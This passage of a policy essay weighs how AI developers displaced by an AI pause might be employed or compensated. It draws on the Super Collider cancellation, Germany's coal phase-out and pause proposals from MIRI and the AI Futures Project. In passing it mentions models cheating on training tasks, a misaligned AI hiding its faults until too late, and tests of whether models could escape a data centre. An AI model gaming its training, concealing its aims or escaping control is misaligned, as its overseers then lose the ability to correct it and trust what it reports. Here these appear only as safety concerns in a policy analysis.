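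Jobs in the same field were scarce. The director of Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory, planned to hire 18 of the collider's 150 high-energy physicists, although about 120 people were about to leave Fermilab. The collider laboratory's deputy director, Fred Gilman, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but others did less well. George Yost, who had helped to lead one of the collider's two big experiments, taught himself the programming language Visual Basic and hoped for contract work while he looked for a permanent job in physics.

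People with computing skills found work more easily. Dave Lambert, a computer scientist, returned to Schlumberger, a former employer, before many of his colleagues had finished packing. The physicist Jim Dunlea joined a consulting firm and was working at Fidelity Investments by February 1994. He found it hard to make employers understand what a particle physicist could do, and was lucky that the firm's president had been one. Reporters may have been more likely to hear from people who had found new jobs, so these cases can't show how common such moves were.

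Foreign physicists probably had the worst prospects. About two dozen Russians had moved to Waxahachie, and one told The Christian Science Monitor, "Bread and milk are more important in Russia now than science" (*Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future*). The Moscow centre that would pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research had not yet opened. Candy and Will Robinson, two American engineers, had left a nuclear weapons laboratory after more than 12 years because they wanted to work on something peaceful. They had left weapons work for the Super Collider without any special programme, and Congress ended the job that had drawn them there.

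Most of these people seem to have found work, but often in jobs that made little use of what they knew. A physicist who had spent years designing a detector could earn a good living writing financial software, but most of that expertise then went unused.

Blyth, a statistician who moved into finance, argues that the cancellation also changed the careers of people who had never worked on the collider. Two of his Harvard roommates, doctoral students in theoretical physics, saw the academic job market collapsing and joined an investment bank. Their cohort, which Blyth calls the "SSC generation", built the mathematical models that banks used to price derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a bundle of mortgages. Confidence in such models contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

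Blyth concedes that it is hard to prove that the cancellation caused the rise of financial engineering, let alone the crash. Banks were already hiring mathematicians and would probably have attracted many physicists anyway. But physicists moved into finance because banks had jobs for them when physics departments didn't, and nobody in government had planned that shift.

Displaced AI developers would have better prospects than the physicists did, because employers would understand their skills more easily. But even if every country joined the pause, employers would hire for whatever work was profitable, which might have little to do with making AI safer.

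### What physics lost

Riordan (2016) judges in *A bridge too far* that the cancellation ended more than four decades of American leadership in high-energy physics, though that lead had been shrinking for over ten years. The work moved to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which in 2012 found the Higgs boson, one of the particles the Super Collider was meant to look for. This was about ten years after the American machine was due to be finished, so the cancellation delayed the discovery but did not prevent it. A pause by the United States alone would probably gain much less time, because the nearest Chinese AI company is thought to be only months behind.

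Particle physics also had trouble attracting and keeping people. *The Black Hole Case (2009)* quotes a particle physicist who said, a decade after the cancellation, that graduate students were "staying away in droves". Established researchers were moving to other subjects, and universities had cut their hiring. In a 2001 survey of young physicists, reported in *Young Physicists' Forum*, fewer than 20% thought the field was keeping enough people. The survey had no question about the collider, and the end of the Cold War had already weakened the case for spending on particle physics, so the cancellation was probably one of several causes.

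Some physicists see these departures more favourably. The magazine Symmetry argued in 2008 that people trained in high-energy physics repay taxpayers by taking valuable skills into medicine, security and finance. The argument is fair for someone who chose to leave, but less comforting to someone like Yost, who wanted to stay.

Supporters of a pause would hope for some of what physicists mourned. If students avoided capabilities research and experienced people changed fields, companies would find it harder to replace anyone who left, and a secret project would have fewer people to recruit. But students might conclude that AI as a whole was finished, and avoid safety research as well. In particle physics, nobody could tell students which parts of the field still had a future, because Congress had cancelled the main project before anyone had planned what would follow it.

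### Germany's bargain over coal

In 2019 Germany still got 28% of its electricity from coal, mostly lignite, a soft brown coal mined in huge open pits and burned nearby. The government had set up a commission in June 2018 to find a social consensus on ending coal power, according to the European Commission. Its 28 members came from industry, unions, environmental groups, universities and local governments in the affected regions. On 26 January 2019 they agreed almost unanimously that Germany should end coal power by 2038 at the latest.

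A law followed in August 2020. Its timetable cuts hard coal and lignite to 15 gigawatts of capacity each in 2022, then hard coal to 8 gigawatts and lignite to 9 in 2030, and both to zero in 2038 (Kraemer 2023, *Coal Power Generation Termination Act*). North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the western lignite field, is now due to finish its phase-out in 2030.

The main payments under the settlement are:

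| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Coal regions | €40 billion | Investment in new industry, research and transport up to 2038 |
| Older workers | €5 billion | Income between losing a job and drawing a pension |
| Lignite plant operators | €4.35 billion | Compensation for closing plants |

The table leaves out hard-coal operators, who had to bid for compensation in auctions. About a tenth of the €49 billion in the table goes directly to workers.

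**The money for workers** is an "adjustment allowance" for people at coal plants and lignite mines who lose their jobs because of the closures at 58 or older. They can receive it for up to five years, until they qualify for a state pension. Payments can start as late as the end of 2043 and run until the end of 2048, according to Revierwende (2024), an advice project for the coal regions. About 20,000 people are expected to qualify as they reach the required age, so the budget allows an average of roughly €250,000 each.

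**The money for regions** is much larger. WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* puts the number of coal workers at about 32,800, so the €40 billion comes to about €1.2 million per job. Workers don't receive this money themselves. Up to €14 billion goes to the lignite regions for projects the states choose, according to a Bundestag paper, and up to €1.09 billion to struggling towns with hard-coal plants. Much of the rest pays for the federal government's own projects.

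In February 2021 the lignite operators signed a contract to close their plants on a fixed schedule in return for compensation. The European Commission approved up to €1.75 billion of this for LEAG, the operator in eastern Germany, only in November 2025 (Bayern Innovativ's *EU releases funds for coal phase-out* (2025)).

Promises that last for decades also depend on governments continuing to fund them. To keep approving allowances in spring 2025, the economics ministry had to ask twice for permission to commit more money than the budget allowed. A Bundestag (2025) paper warned that without this permission, people already given notice would have been treated worse than colleagues who had left earlier.

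### Who the allowance helped

The economists Luke Haywood, Markus Janser and Nicolas Koch estimated how much lignite workers stood to lose, and found that the allowance was poorly targeted. They took social security records for all 140,000 people who had worked in lignite mining for at least six consecutive months between 1975 and 2017. They used these careers to model what the roughly 10,000 current workers could earn elsewhere, and compared that with what they would earn if mining continued. MCC's *Der Kohleausstieg lässt sich billiger organisieren als in Deutschland praktiziert* (2024) summarises the study.

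With no help from the state, an immediate closure would cost the workers €4.2 billion in lifetime income, or about €420,000 each. A closure in 2030 would cost them €2.2 billion, and one in 2038 €1.5 billion. Most of the loss would come from taking worse-paid and less secure jobs, rather than from unemployment. People in mid-career would therefore lose the most, because they had reached high wages and would otherwise have kept them for many years.

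These people can receive the allowance only if they are still in the industry at 58. It costs €1.6 billion for lignite mining alone, largely because it replaces early-retirement payments that the companies would otherwise have made, so some of the money for older workers in effect subsidises their employers.

The economists recommend wage insurance instead. If a miner took a worse-paid job outside coal, the state would make up the difference for five years. In their model, this costs €0.6 billion, removes almost all of the loss and keeps people in work. These are simulations, and real miners might change jobs more slowly than the model assumes. But the estimates are based on the careers of people who left the industry, which is much better evidence than governments usually have when they plan a closure.

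Like miners in mid-career, AI developers displaced by a pause could find other work, but it would pay far less. Wage insurance would suit them better than early retirement, since hardly any of them are near 58. But in the earlier example of a two-year pause by all companies, it would replace the engineer's $300,000 of lost salary and none of the $3 million of lost shares.

### Whether compensation won consent

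The organised groups accepted the German settlement. Kraemer reports that unions and employers' associations played a crucial part in the commission, and that the DGB, the main union federation, called the commission's recommendations exemplary. The DGB then pressed for terms including protection under collective agreements for staff of hard-coal plants and equal rights to the allowance. The lignite industry's association told parliament that it supported carrying out the recommendations in full (DEBRIV's *Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie des Deutschen Bundestags*).

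This is good evidence that the package as a whole was acceptable, but it doesn't show how much the money contributed, because the commission also gave the industry 19 years. The economists estimate that waiting until 2038 cuts workers' losses by nearly two-thirds compared with immediate closure, even without any state payments. Even with the money on offer, the main industry federation, the BDI, still opposed a quicker exit, though it did not campaign hard against it.

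Evidence from other countries supports this. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the countries that have pledged to phase out coal compensate those who lose by it. Compensation worldwide totals more than $200 billion, and countries with more ambitious pledges pay more. One of the researchers told RenewEconomy that such spending had made the closures "politically feasible".

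That may well be right, but the pattern would look similar if compensation had no effect on consent. A country that closes more plants in less time causes more damage to compensate, and rich countries can more easily afford both a fast closure and generous payments. The study also doesn't measure whether workers or voters changed their minds. Most of the money goes to governments and companies, and only a small share directly to workers, so it mainly buys the agreement of institutions.

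### Why AI staff would be harder to compensate

AI developers have no institution that could make such an agreement for them. The German unions could negotiate for coal workers and then defend the result to their members. OpenAI's staff organised very quickly in 2023, but they had a single demand and a leader who wanted his job back. Nobody could have promised on their behalf that they would stay out of capabilities research for five years in return for a payment.

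AI developers are also much less tied to a place than lignite miners. Many miners own homes in areas with few other good employers, so a new factory or railway nearby benefits them even if they never work there. Such projects also give their mayors and state governments a reason to back the closure. San Francisco does not need a new industry to survive an AI pause, and an engineer who disliked the terms could move to another city, or to a country that had not paused.

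Advance notice would be the hardest thing to offer AI developers. Germany could let most of its coal workers approach retirement before the last plant closed, because another year of burning coal did limited extra harm. People who want a pause because the next model might be uncontrollable cannot give its developers 19 years' notice. A pause would be more like the immediate closure in the German study, which was by far the most expensive for workers.

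A government might find it easier to bargain with AI companies than with their staff. Germany signed a contract with a handful of lignite operators, and a government could do the same with the few companies that train frontier models. If the payment supported the share price, it would also benefit employees who hold shares, and the government would not have to decide who counted as a capabilities researcher. But compensating for a loss of even a tenth of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would cost $125 billion, more than twice what Germany promised its coal regions, older workers and lignite operators combined.

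## Proposals for what AI developers would do during a pause

Germany's coal settlement gave older workers an income until they could draw a pension, but a 27-year-old AI engineer would need work as well as an income. Detailed proposals for a pause cover controlling chips in much more depth than employing staff, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a prestigious programme, fellowship or prize for former AI developers. The proposals do imply other work, such as safety research, inspecting data centres and building specialised AI systems, but they mostly leave open who would do it and why a capabilities researcher would want to.

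### Penalties and incentives in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on penalties. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near restricted subjects, tells them where the limits are and punishes those who cross them. Scher and colleagues think the punishments may need to be severe. They point to the fines and prison terms in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest in a footnote that governments might treat deliberately developing superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

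Some capabilities researchers might keep their jobs, because the treaty's technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under government monitoring, and "banned" work, which would have to stop. The body could also change the boundary later, so a researcher deciding whether to support the treaty could not be sure which category their work would end up in.

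The commentary on the draft briefly argues that incentives can complement penalties for experts "who may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". As evidence, it cites the ISTC, the Moscow centre that funded former weapons scientists. It also cites Project Overcast, a secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for "controlling researchers by simply paying them well". It does not specify salaries, a budget, the number of places or the work involved. The draft's only specific incentive is the money and asylum that states could offer to researchers who report violations.

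Neither precedent fits a pause well. The ISTC reached many weapons scientists, but the evidence that it changed what they did is weak. Under Project Overcast, the Germans went on building rockets, now for the US Army, and the best known of them, Wernher von Braun, later led the design of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. A government enforcing a pause could pay AI developers as Overcast paid the Germans, but it couldn't let them continue the same work. Overcast is probably a better guide to what a country outside the treaty would do, which is to hire the researchers whom treaty members had put out of work.

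Scher and colleagues do not expect many people to be punished under the treaty. They write that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so making dangerous research socially unacceptable would probably deter them. That seems right for most people with families and mortgages. But the treaty would end many capabilities researchers' jobs, so their willingness to obey it would depend partly on whether they could find other good ones.

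Enforcing the treaty would create some of those jobs. Governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor large data centres. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and former capabilities researchers would be good at recognising unfamiliar algorithms. Engineers would also have to develop much of the monitoring equipment, because present technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit.

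These jobs would probably number in the hundreds or low thousands. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. If the treaty required two at each of 500 data centres (an invented figure), it would need 1,000 inspectors. Many of them would come from outside the country where most displaced developers live, since the United States and China would each want to check on the other. The work might also bore someone who used to train new models.

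The draft's plan also depends on safety researchers, because one condition it suggests for lifting the restrictions is a strong field of alignment research with years of success. But its articles on research cover what researchers must stop doing, not how to attract them to alignment work.

### Plan A and the existing companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a slowdown during which most AI company staff could stay with their current employer. The scenario recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until about 2040. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

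The plan begins with a worldwide halt to new training runs while the two governments negotiate, according to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest. The pause lasts a couple of years, according to Semafor. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then start training again in monitored data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the two governments set a limit on how capable the models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

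Under Plan A, people who manage large training runs would have none to manage during the first halt, but most product staff could keep working. Capabilities researchers would then work under a speed limit. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of anything like this plan happening at 5–20%.

A slowdown might even protect researchers' jobs. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said it would be much better if AI companies automated their own jobs last, but that they were doing the opposite. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Plan A would prevent the rapid progress that such automation could cause, so researchers might stay employed longer than they would in a race.

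This is a good argument to put to staff who fear for their jobs, but it may not persuade those who own a lot of company stock. A company that automated its own research might become far more valuable, and a researcher with $10 million in shares could gain more from the rise in their value than they lost in salary.

Plan A would give capabilities researchers several kinds of work for which they already have the skills:

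- **Repairing training tasks.** Kokotajlo says companies try to remove coding tasks that a model can solve only by cheating, but have other priorities while they are racing.
- **Keeping models' reasoning readable.** Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words. A design that passed complex internal representations forward instead might be more efficient, but people would find it much harder to spot a model's plans. Engineers could improve the readable designs even if they cost more to run.
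- **Attacking the defences.** People would work with deliberately misaligned AIs to test whether a model could escape from its data centre.
- **Building monitoring equipment.** Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions for this now. He estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total.

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, and has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Those grants are one of the few sources of money for work a pause would need, though they aren't specifically for displaced developers.

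Later in the plan, people would do only a small part of the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans worked on alignment, so he wants vast numbers of AIs to do most of it. Alexander describes investing "tens of billions of researcher-years". The 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies would supply 50,000 researcher-years in a decade, less than 1/200,000 of that. On these assumptions, the developers matter most at the beginning, before anyone can trust the AIs to help, and later to check the AIs' work.

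One of the plan's authors said in an online reply to a critic that many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years and would hopefully make progress with them (*AI 2040*). This would open safety research to far more people than the companies employ, but access alone would not give them an income.

Scher and colleagues are much less confident that AIs can do this research. Early AIs may not be able to solve the problem, and may not be trustworthy enough to try. More capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to create. If Scher and colleagues are right, human researchers would have to do much more of the work, and moving thousands of capable people into safety research would be much more valuable than under Plan A.

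### Who would pay under Plan A

The companies could pay their staff from sales, because they would keep serving customers throughout. Later, the government would pay everyone a "citizen's dividend" from the proceeds of AI. In the scenario, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. AI developers would not need a special fund in such a rich economy. But the dividend would start several years after the first halt, and by then a recent recruit with rent to pay might already have been out of work for some time.

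These forecasts also weaken the case for conventional retraining. Alexander suggests asking any politician who promises a retraining programme where they think all of this will end up. If AIs can do most white-collar work by the mid-2030s, an engineer who spent two years qualifying as an accountant would soon need to change jobs again.

Staff would probably lose much of the value of their shares even if they kept their salaries. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods, and Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the internal numbers that make up a finished model). Companies would lose many of the trade secrets that support their valuations. Competitors would then catch up, and Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity. Researchers would, however, regain the freedom to publish, which Stern's biologists had accepted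 lower salaries to keep.

In a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, the plan predicts "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies", because those companies would otherwise gain enormous power. *Executive summary* itself objects that the plan says too little about rewarding safety research, although the plan succeeds only if that research does. Kokotajlo argues that publishing everything would make safety research much better, since outsiders could study how companies trained their models. That would help people who already want to do the research, but it would give a well-paid capabilities researcher little reason to join them.

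### Limiting chips instead of research

A variant of Plan A would let more capabilities researchers continue their current work. Plan A involves building many more data centres while trying to suppress improvements in algorithms. Tom Davidson, who also writes about the risks of rapid AI progress, instead proposes limiting new chips and restricting research less. One person who worked on *AI 2040* for months also prefers this version, and estimated in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that restricting chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

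Governments could enforce limits on chips more easily than limits on ideas, and people who invent training methods would keep the most interesting part of their jobs. Davidson's main reason for limiting chips is safety. If a deal allowed new data centres and then collapsed, companies could use all those chips to race much faster than before.

Kokotajlo would be happy with this variant but prefers his own, because governments can't undo the discovery of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. He also suspects that new AI designs are more dangerous than larger numbers of existing models. The variant that is easiest on capabilities researchers would therefore also leave the most lasting gains in capability. It would be a slowdown rather than a pause, since the models would keep improving.

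### An industry of specialised systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous at once. A system without one of these properties, such as a program that predicts protein shapes but can do little else, would be much easier for people to control. Scher and colleagues count his 2025 essay among the plans for preventing superintelligence until the world is ready.

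Their own draft would allow a similar industry, since it encourages research on particular applications and lets companies build new products on existing models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI progress stopped completely, the next 20 years would bring changes as large as those the internet brought, because businesses have barely begun to explore what current models can do.

This proposal could probably employ more people than any of the others. Private customers would pay for the work, so it would not depend on a government renewing a grant every year. AI engineers could use much of their experience, such as preparing data, spreading a training run over many chips and finding out why a run has failed. They would usually have to learn about the application as well. A drug company would want someone who could work with chemists, and a hospital would expect engineers to understand why doctors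 distrust a diagnosis they cannot check.

Building specialised systems can bring great prestige. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took far less computing power to train than a large language model. But most specialised systems are more ordinary, and someone who joined an AI company to help build a mind more capable than their own might not be satisfied working on software that schedules hospital beds.

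The other difficulty is that specialised work can turn into general capabilities research. A company that wanted a better research assistant for chemists might improve it most by making the underlying model better at reasoning in general. Scher and colleagues propose letting American and Chinese auditors work inside former AI research organisations and organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. That would help, but frontier companies that moved into specialised systems would have foreign auditors in their offices, perhaps for decades.

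Working on tool AI would also do little for someone who wants to use the pause to make general AI safe. Engineers would stay busy and well paid, and some might cure diseases, but most would learn nothing about how to control a superintelligence.

### Research on raising human intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They want people to use the time partly to make humans more intelligent, because they believe alignment may be too hard for today's researchers but that much more intelligent people might succeed. Possible methods include choosing embryos by their genes, editing genes and connecting brains to computers.

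A commenter on *AI 2040* asked why it had left human enhancement out of Plan S, its outline of a much longer and stricter halt. Kokotajlo replied that enhancement was one of several ways the world could become better prepared, and seemed less important to him than some others. He said that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster, or that brain implants might make their users slightly insane while scientists were still working on safer versions. He was also reluctant to raise such a contentious subject without a strong reason.

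The commenter defended intelligence enhancement by imagining the opposite. If everyone's IQ were 45 points (three standard deviations) lower, people would probably never notice the danger from superintelligence, even if they somehow managed to build it. A population 45 points above today's might therefore see solutions that nobody has thought of. The commenter compared going ahead without enhancement to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

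Kokotajlo replied that raising a whole population's intelligence by that much was almost impossible within 30 years and still unlikely within 60. That is a strong objection to the commenter's version, but Yudkowsky and Soares's hope doesn't depend on changing everyone, since a few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough. But a child born from a selected embryo in 2030 would not be doing research until the 2050s. Enhancing adults could be quicker if someone found a safe way to do it. The proposal therefore makes sense for a pause of decades but is little use for one of two years.

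It would also employ few AI developers. Some would have useful skills, since predicting traits from DNA and interpreting brain signals both involve machine learning, but most of the work would need biologists and doctors, and trials would take years. Pay would probably have to come from philanthropists or from governments willing to defend an unpopular programme. A capabilities researcher who liked hard problems might find the work fascinating, but a government seeking public support for a pause would have good reason not to make it the main programme.

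### Whether safety research could absorb thousands of newcomers

Safety research is the most obvious destination for displaced developers, but it is a small field. Olson estimates that the leading companies have perhaps a few hundred people working on safety. Thousands of newcomers would need problems to work on and people to check their results.

Suppose 400 experienced researchers each train two newcomers a year, and 5,000 developers want to join. In the first column of the table, everyone who finishes training can supervise others the next year. In the second, only a quarter can. **All the figures are invented except the 5,000.**

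| End of year | Trained, if all can then supervise | Trained, if a quarter can |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The field could take all 5,000 developers within three or four years, fast enough for MIRI's pause. In a one-year pause, 84% of them would still be waiting for a supervisor when it ended. This estimate is too pessimistic about experienced people, since someone who has run hundreds of training experiments may need weeks of guidance rather than a year. It is also unlikely that all 5,000 would apply. If a fifth did and the rest went to work on products or in other industries, the field would have room for all the applicants early in the second year.

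Developers' skills would transfer better to some kinds of safety research than to others. An engineer who builds training tasks can learn to find tasks that reward cheating, and one who monitors training runs could help monitor AI agents. Few developers would be as well prepared to help decide what values an AI should have, or to develop a mathematical theory of safe AI, which Plan A describes as a hoped-for eventual replacement for today's methods.

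Kokotajlo notes that some people at AI companies don't think the dangers are real. They could still repair training tasks or secure a data centre, but they would be poor choices to lead research on those dangers.

A more serious concern is that newcomers would have a financial interest in whether alignment was judged to be solved. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked, among other conditions. Former capabilities researchers who still held shares would gain if that agreement came early. Most would probably be honest, but people find it easy to accept a result that would make them rich. Kokotajlo wants years of work mainly because a smart, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late. A researcher eager to resume training might not look hard enough for those faults. People without shares in AI companies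 should therefore judge whether the problem has been solved.

### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Some safety research makes AI systems more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its training. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop it, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract a mass audience. Defenders of the method can reply that it also made models much better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, so companies would have struggled to do without it.

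How much this matters depends on the terms of the pause. A technique that made models both safer and more capable would be acceptable under Plan A as long as the models stayed below the ceiling, but it could undermine the whole treaty under MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. A safety technique that made training three times as efficient would therefore equal a year of ordinary progress in methods.

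Work on small computers isn't necessarily harmless either. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. A programme could safely pay thousands of people to study small models if the second commenter is right, but it should not pay them to look for better learning algorithms if the first is.

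### Research without the largest computers

The first commenter also believes that the most promising safety research, such as the largely theoretical work of MIRI and of independent researchers like Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, needs hardly any computing power. The commenter expects computing power to remain useless to this work for decades. This is a minority view among researchers at the leading companies, who mostly study how real models behave.

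MIRI's draft would sharply limit what such people could train without supervision. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running at 40% of full speed would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold above which training needs approval. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 30 times that many operations. The same 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit even for approved runs.

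A researcher who joined an AI company for access to its chips would not be excited by a grant that came with 16 of them. The grant would be much less attractive than an offer from a company outside the treaty, but it would be more appealing if no lawful employer could offer more chips.

The comparison also understates the prospects for safety research as a whole. Under the draft, companies could keep running their existing models, so researchers could study how those models work and test their behaviour with far more than 16 chips, provided the work took place in a monitored data centre. With the largest training runs stopped, safety teams would face less competition from colleagues for computing power. Plan A would keep adding chips, partly because safer methods may need more of them. Kokotajlo gives the example of a technique that works well but takes ten times as much computing power to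 train and run.

OpenAI has already tried to give safety research some of the prestige of capabilities research. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to automate alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Leike resigned less than a year later, complaining that the team had too little computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Famous leaders and a public promise were not enough to protect its resources while the rest of the company was racing to improve its models. A pause would remove much of that competition for chips, but a company that expected to resume training soon might still keep its best people preparing for the next model.

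## How a transition programme for AI developers could be designed

The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power suggests that the designers of a programme for displaced developers should decide who controls its money and chips, as well as whom it admits and what it pays them. Earlier cases offer some guidance, though none closely matches an AI pause.

| Case | People affected | What they were offered | What happened | What does not carry over to AI |
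|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | About 770 staff | Jobs at Microsoft | The board gave way and the staff stayed | If every company paused, no lawful rival could offer the same work |
| Mirror-life halt, 2024 | A few laboratories | Nothing | By July 2026 no group was known to be making a mirror microbe | The biologists had little money at stake and plenty of other research |
| Google DeepMind's British contracts | Departing researchers | Pay, for some, during a wait of up to a year | Researchers complained about the wait | California does not enforce non-compete clauses |
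| ISTC, from 1994 | Soviet weapons scientists | Grants for civilian research, usually half-time | About 69,000 took part by 2007, with uncertain effect | The scientists were poor, and could still do weapons work |
| US Energy Department programme, from 1994 | Soviet weapons scientists | Extra pay, then private jobs | Many of those paid claimed no weapons experience | Private employers already want AI developers |
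| Super Collider, 1993 | About 2,250 staff | 60 days' pay, $15,000 and insurance | About half the physicists found work outside physics within a year | Congress only had to stop paying for the work |
| German coal, from 2019 | About 32,800 workers | Income for older workers and €40 billion for regions | Unions and employers accepted closure by 2038 | AI staff are young and mobile, and would get little notice |

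Nobody seems to have published a full design for a transition programme for AI developers. The recommendations below are inferences from these cases, except where a named person or organisation proposes them.

### Who would qualify

A programme could admit everyone who worked at certain companies, or only people who did certain kinds of work. The first rule is easier to check but would admit thousands of salespeople and recruiters. The second fits the programme's purpose better but depends on good records of each person's work.

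AI companies know who designed their training runs and who used the chips, so a transition programme could check applicants' claims about their work against company records. The companies would have to agree to share those records, preferably before a pause began. The US Energy Department had no such records for its programme for weapons scientists. After GAO criticised that programme in 1999, Congress barred it from paying anyone who had not worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, but GAO's 2007 audit still found many participants who claimed no such experience.

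The rules would also need a cut-off date earlier than the first public announcement, so that nobody took a capabilities job to qualify. Covering only people who were still employed on that date would be a mistake. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If a pause had begun a month later, a rule limited to current employees would have excluded him while paying the colleagues who stayed. It would also give worried researchers who expected a pause a reason to keep doing capabilities research until it came. A better rule would admit anyone who had done this research for at least six months in the three years before the cut-off date.

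MIRI's draft treaty would displace chip designers too, because it restricts work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers. An international programme might therefore need nearly twice as many places as one for AI companies alone.

### Salary and equity

Replacing salaries would compensate developers for only a small part of what they would lose. In the earlier example of a two-year pause by all companies, it would cover less than a tenth.

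Replacing equity would cost far more. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their listing price, compensating its employees for the loss would cost about $116 billion, and most of the money would go to people who were already rich. Employees compensated with new shares in the same company would also keep a financial interest in ending the pause early. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Researchers who judge whether it is safe to resume training would be more credible if they, too, had no financial interest in the company's valuation.

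The best compromise is probably for the programme to replace salaries up to a cap, perhaps $350,000, and leave equity to the companies. A company could let its employees' shares keep vesting or pay a fixed cash sum for unvested grants. This arrangement wouldn't win over someone who had just lost $5 million on their shares, but it would help recent recruits, who have little saved and might otherwise accept the first offer from abroad.

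Developers who took ordinary jobs could receive wage insurance instead, like the scheme German economists recommended for miners. If the insurance covered the whole pay cut, an engineer who moved from a $350,000 job to a $200,000 one would cost the programme $150,000 a year.

### Paid leave or projects

Paid leave is easy to run because nobody has to supervise it, and some people would welcome it. But DeepMind's researchers disliked being kept out of their field even on full pay, and a researcher with nothing to do has good reason to listen to recruiters. The ISTC's projects gave scientists work, though its staff had to spend a lot of time helping them write proposals.

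A programme could offer up to six months of leave followed by a project. People would start their projects at different times, which would help because experienced safety researchers could supervise only some of them at first. Some would find a job during their leave and never need a project. For the first round, the programme should have projects ready to join, such as building monitoring equipment or repairing training tasks that reward cheating, so that nobody has to learn how to apply for a grant before starting work.

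### Giving the work standing

Capabilities researchers are used to being chosen from many applicants and working with people they admire. A programme open to everyone who had lost a job would offer neither. A transition programme could therefore give salary support to all who qualified and also run a competitive fellowship with perhaps 500 places. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, is a small precedent for this kind of selection. Its reviewers chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

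Developers would be easier to attract in groups with their peers. The fellowship could accept applications from teams of about five, as the ISTC did with its projects, and let each team bring in one or two experienced safety researchers. A well-known researcher who joined early would probably attract more applicants than a higher salary would.

**Equipment** matters to people who chose an employer partly for its chips. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers outside researchers a stipend, access to its models and technical support for six months from September 2026, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). That may be enough for a newcomer, but someone who has trained frontier models would also want to alter them and examine their internal workings. The programme should lease its own computing power or publish how much each company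 had provided, so that everyone could see if a company gave less than it promised.

Allowing **publication** would cost little, and the biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for it. Reviewers would first need to check each paper for methods that make training more efficient. They should have a fixed time to answer, perhaps a month, because researchers who waited a year for permission would hardly feel free to publish.

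**Prizes** are also cheap. Ten $1 million prizes a year would add less than half a percent to the cost of supporting 5,000 people. Few researchers would change careers for a prize they might not win, but prizes can show outsiders whose work other experts respect. Some should go to people who find flaws in a supposedly safe method, since researchers who want the pause to end have little reason to look for its flaws.

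A National Research Council committee had the impression that the ISTC had given hope even to weapons scientists who never received a grant. If the committee was right, this suggests that a fellowship could influence more people than it employs.

### How long support lasts and whether people may return

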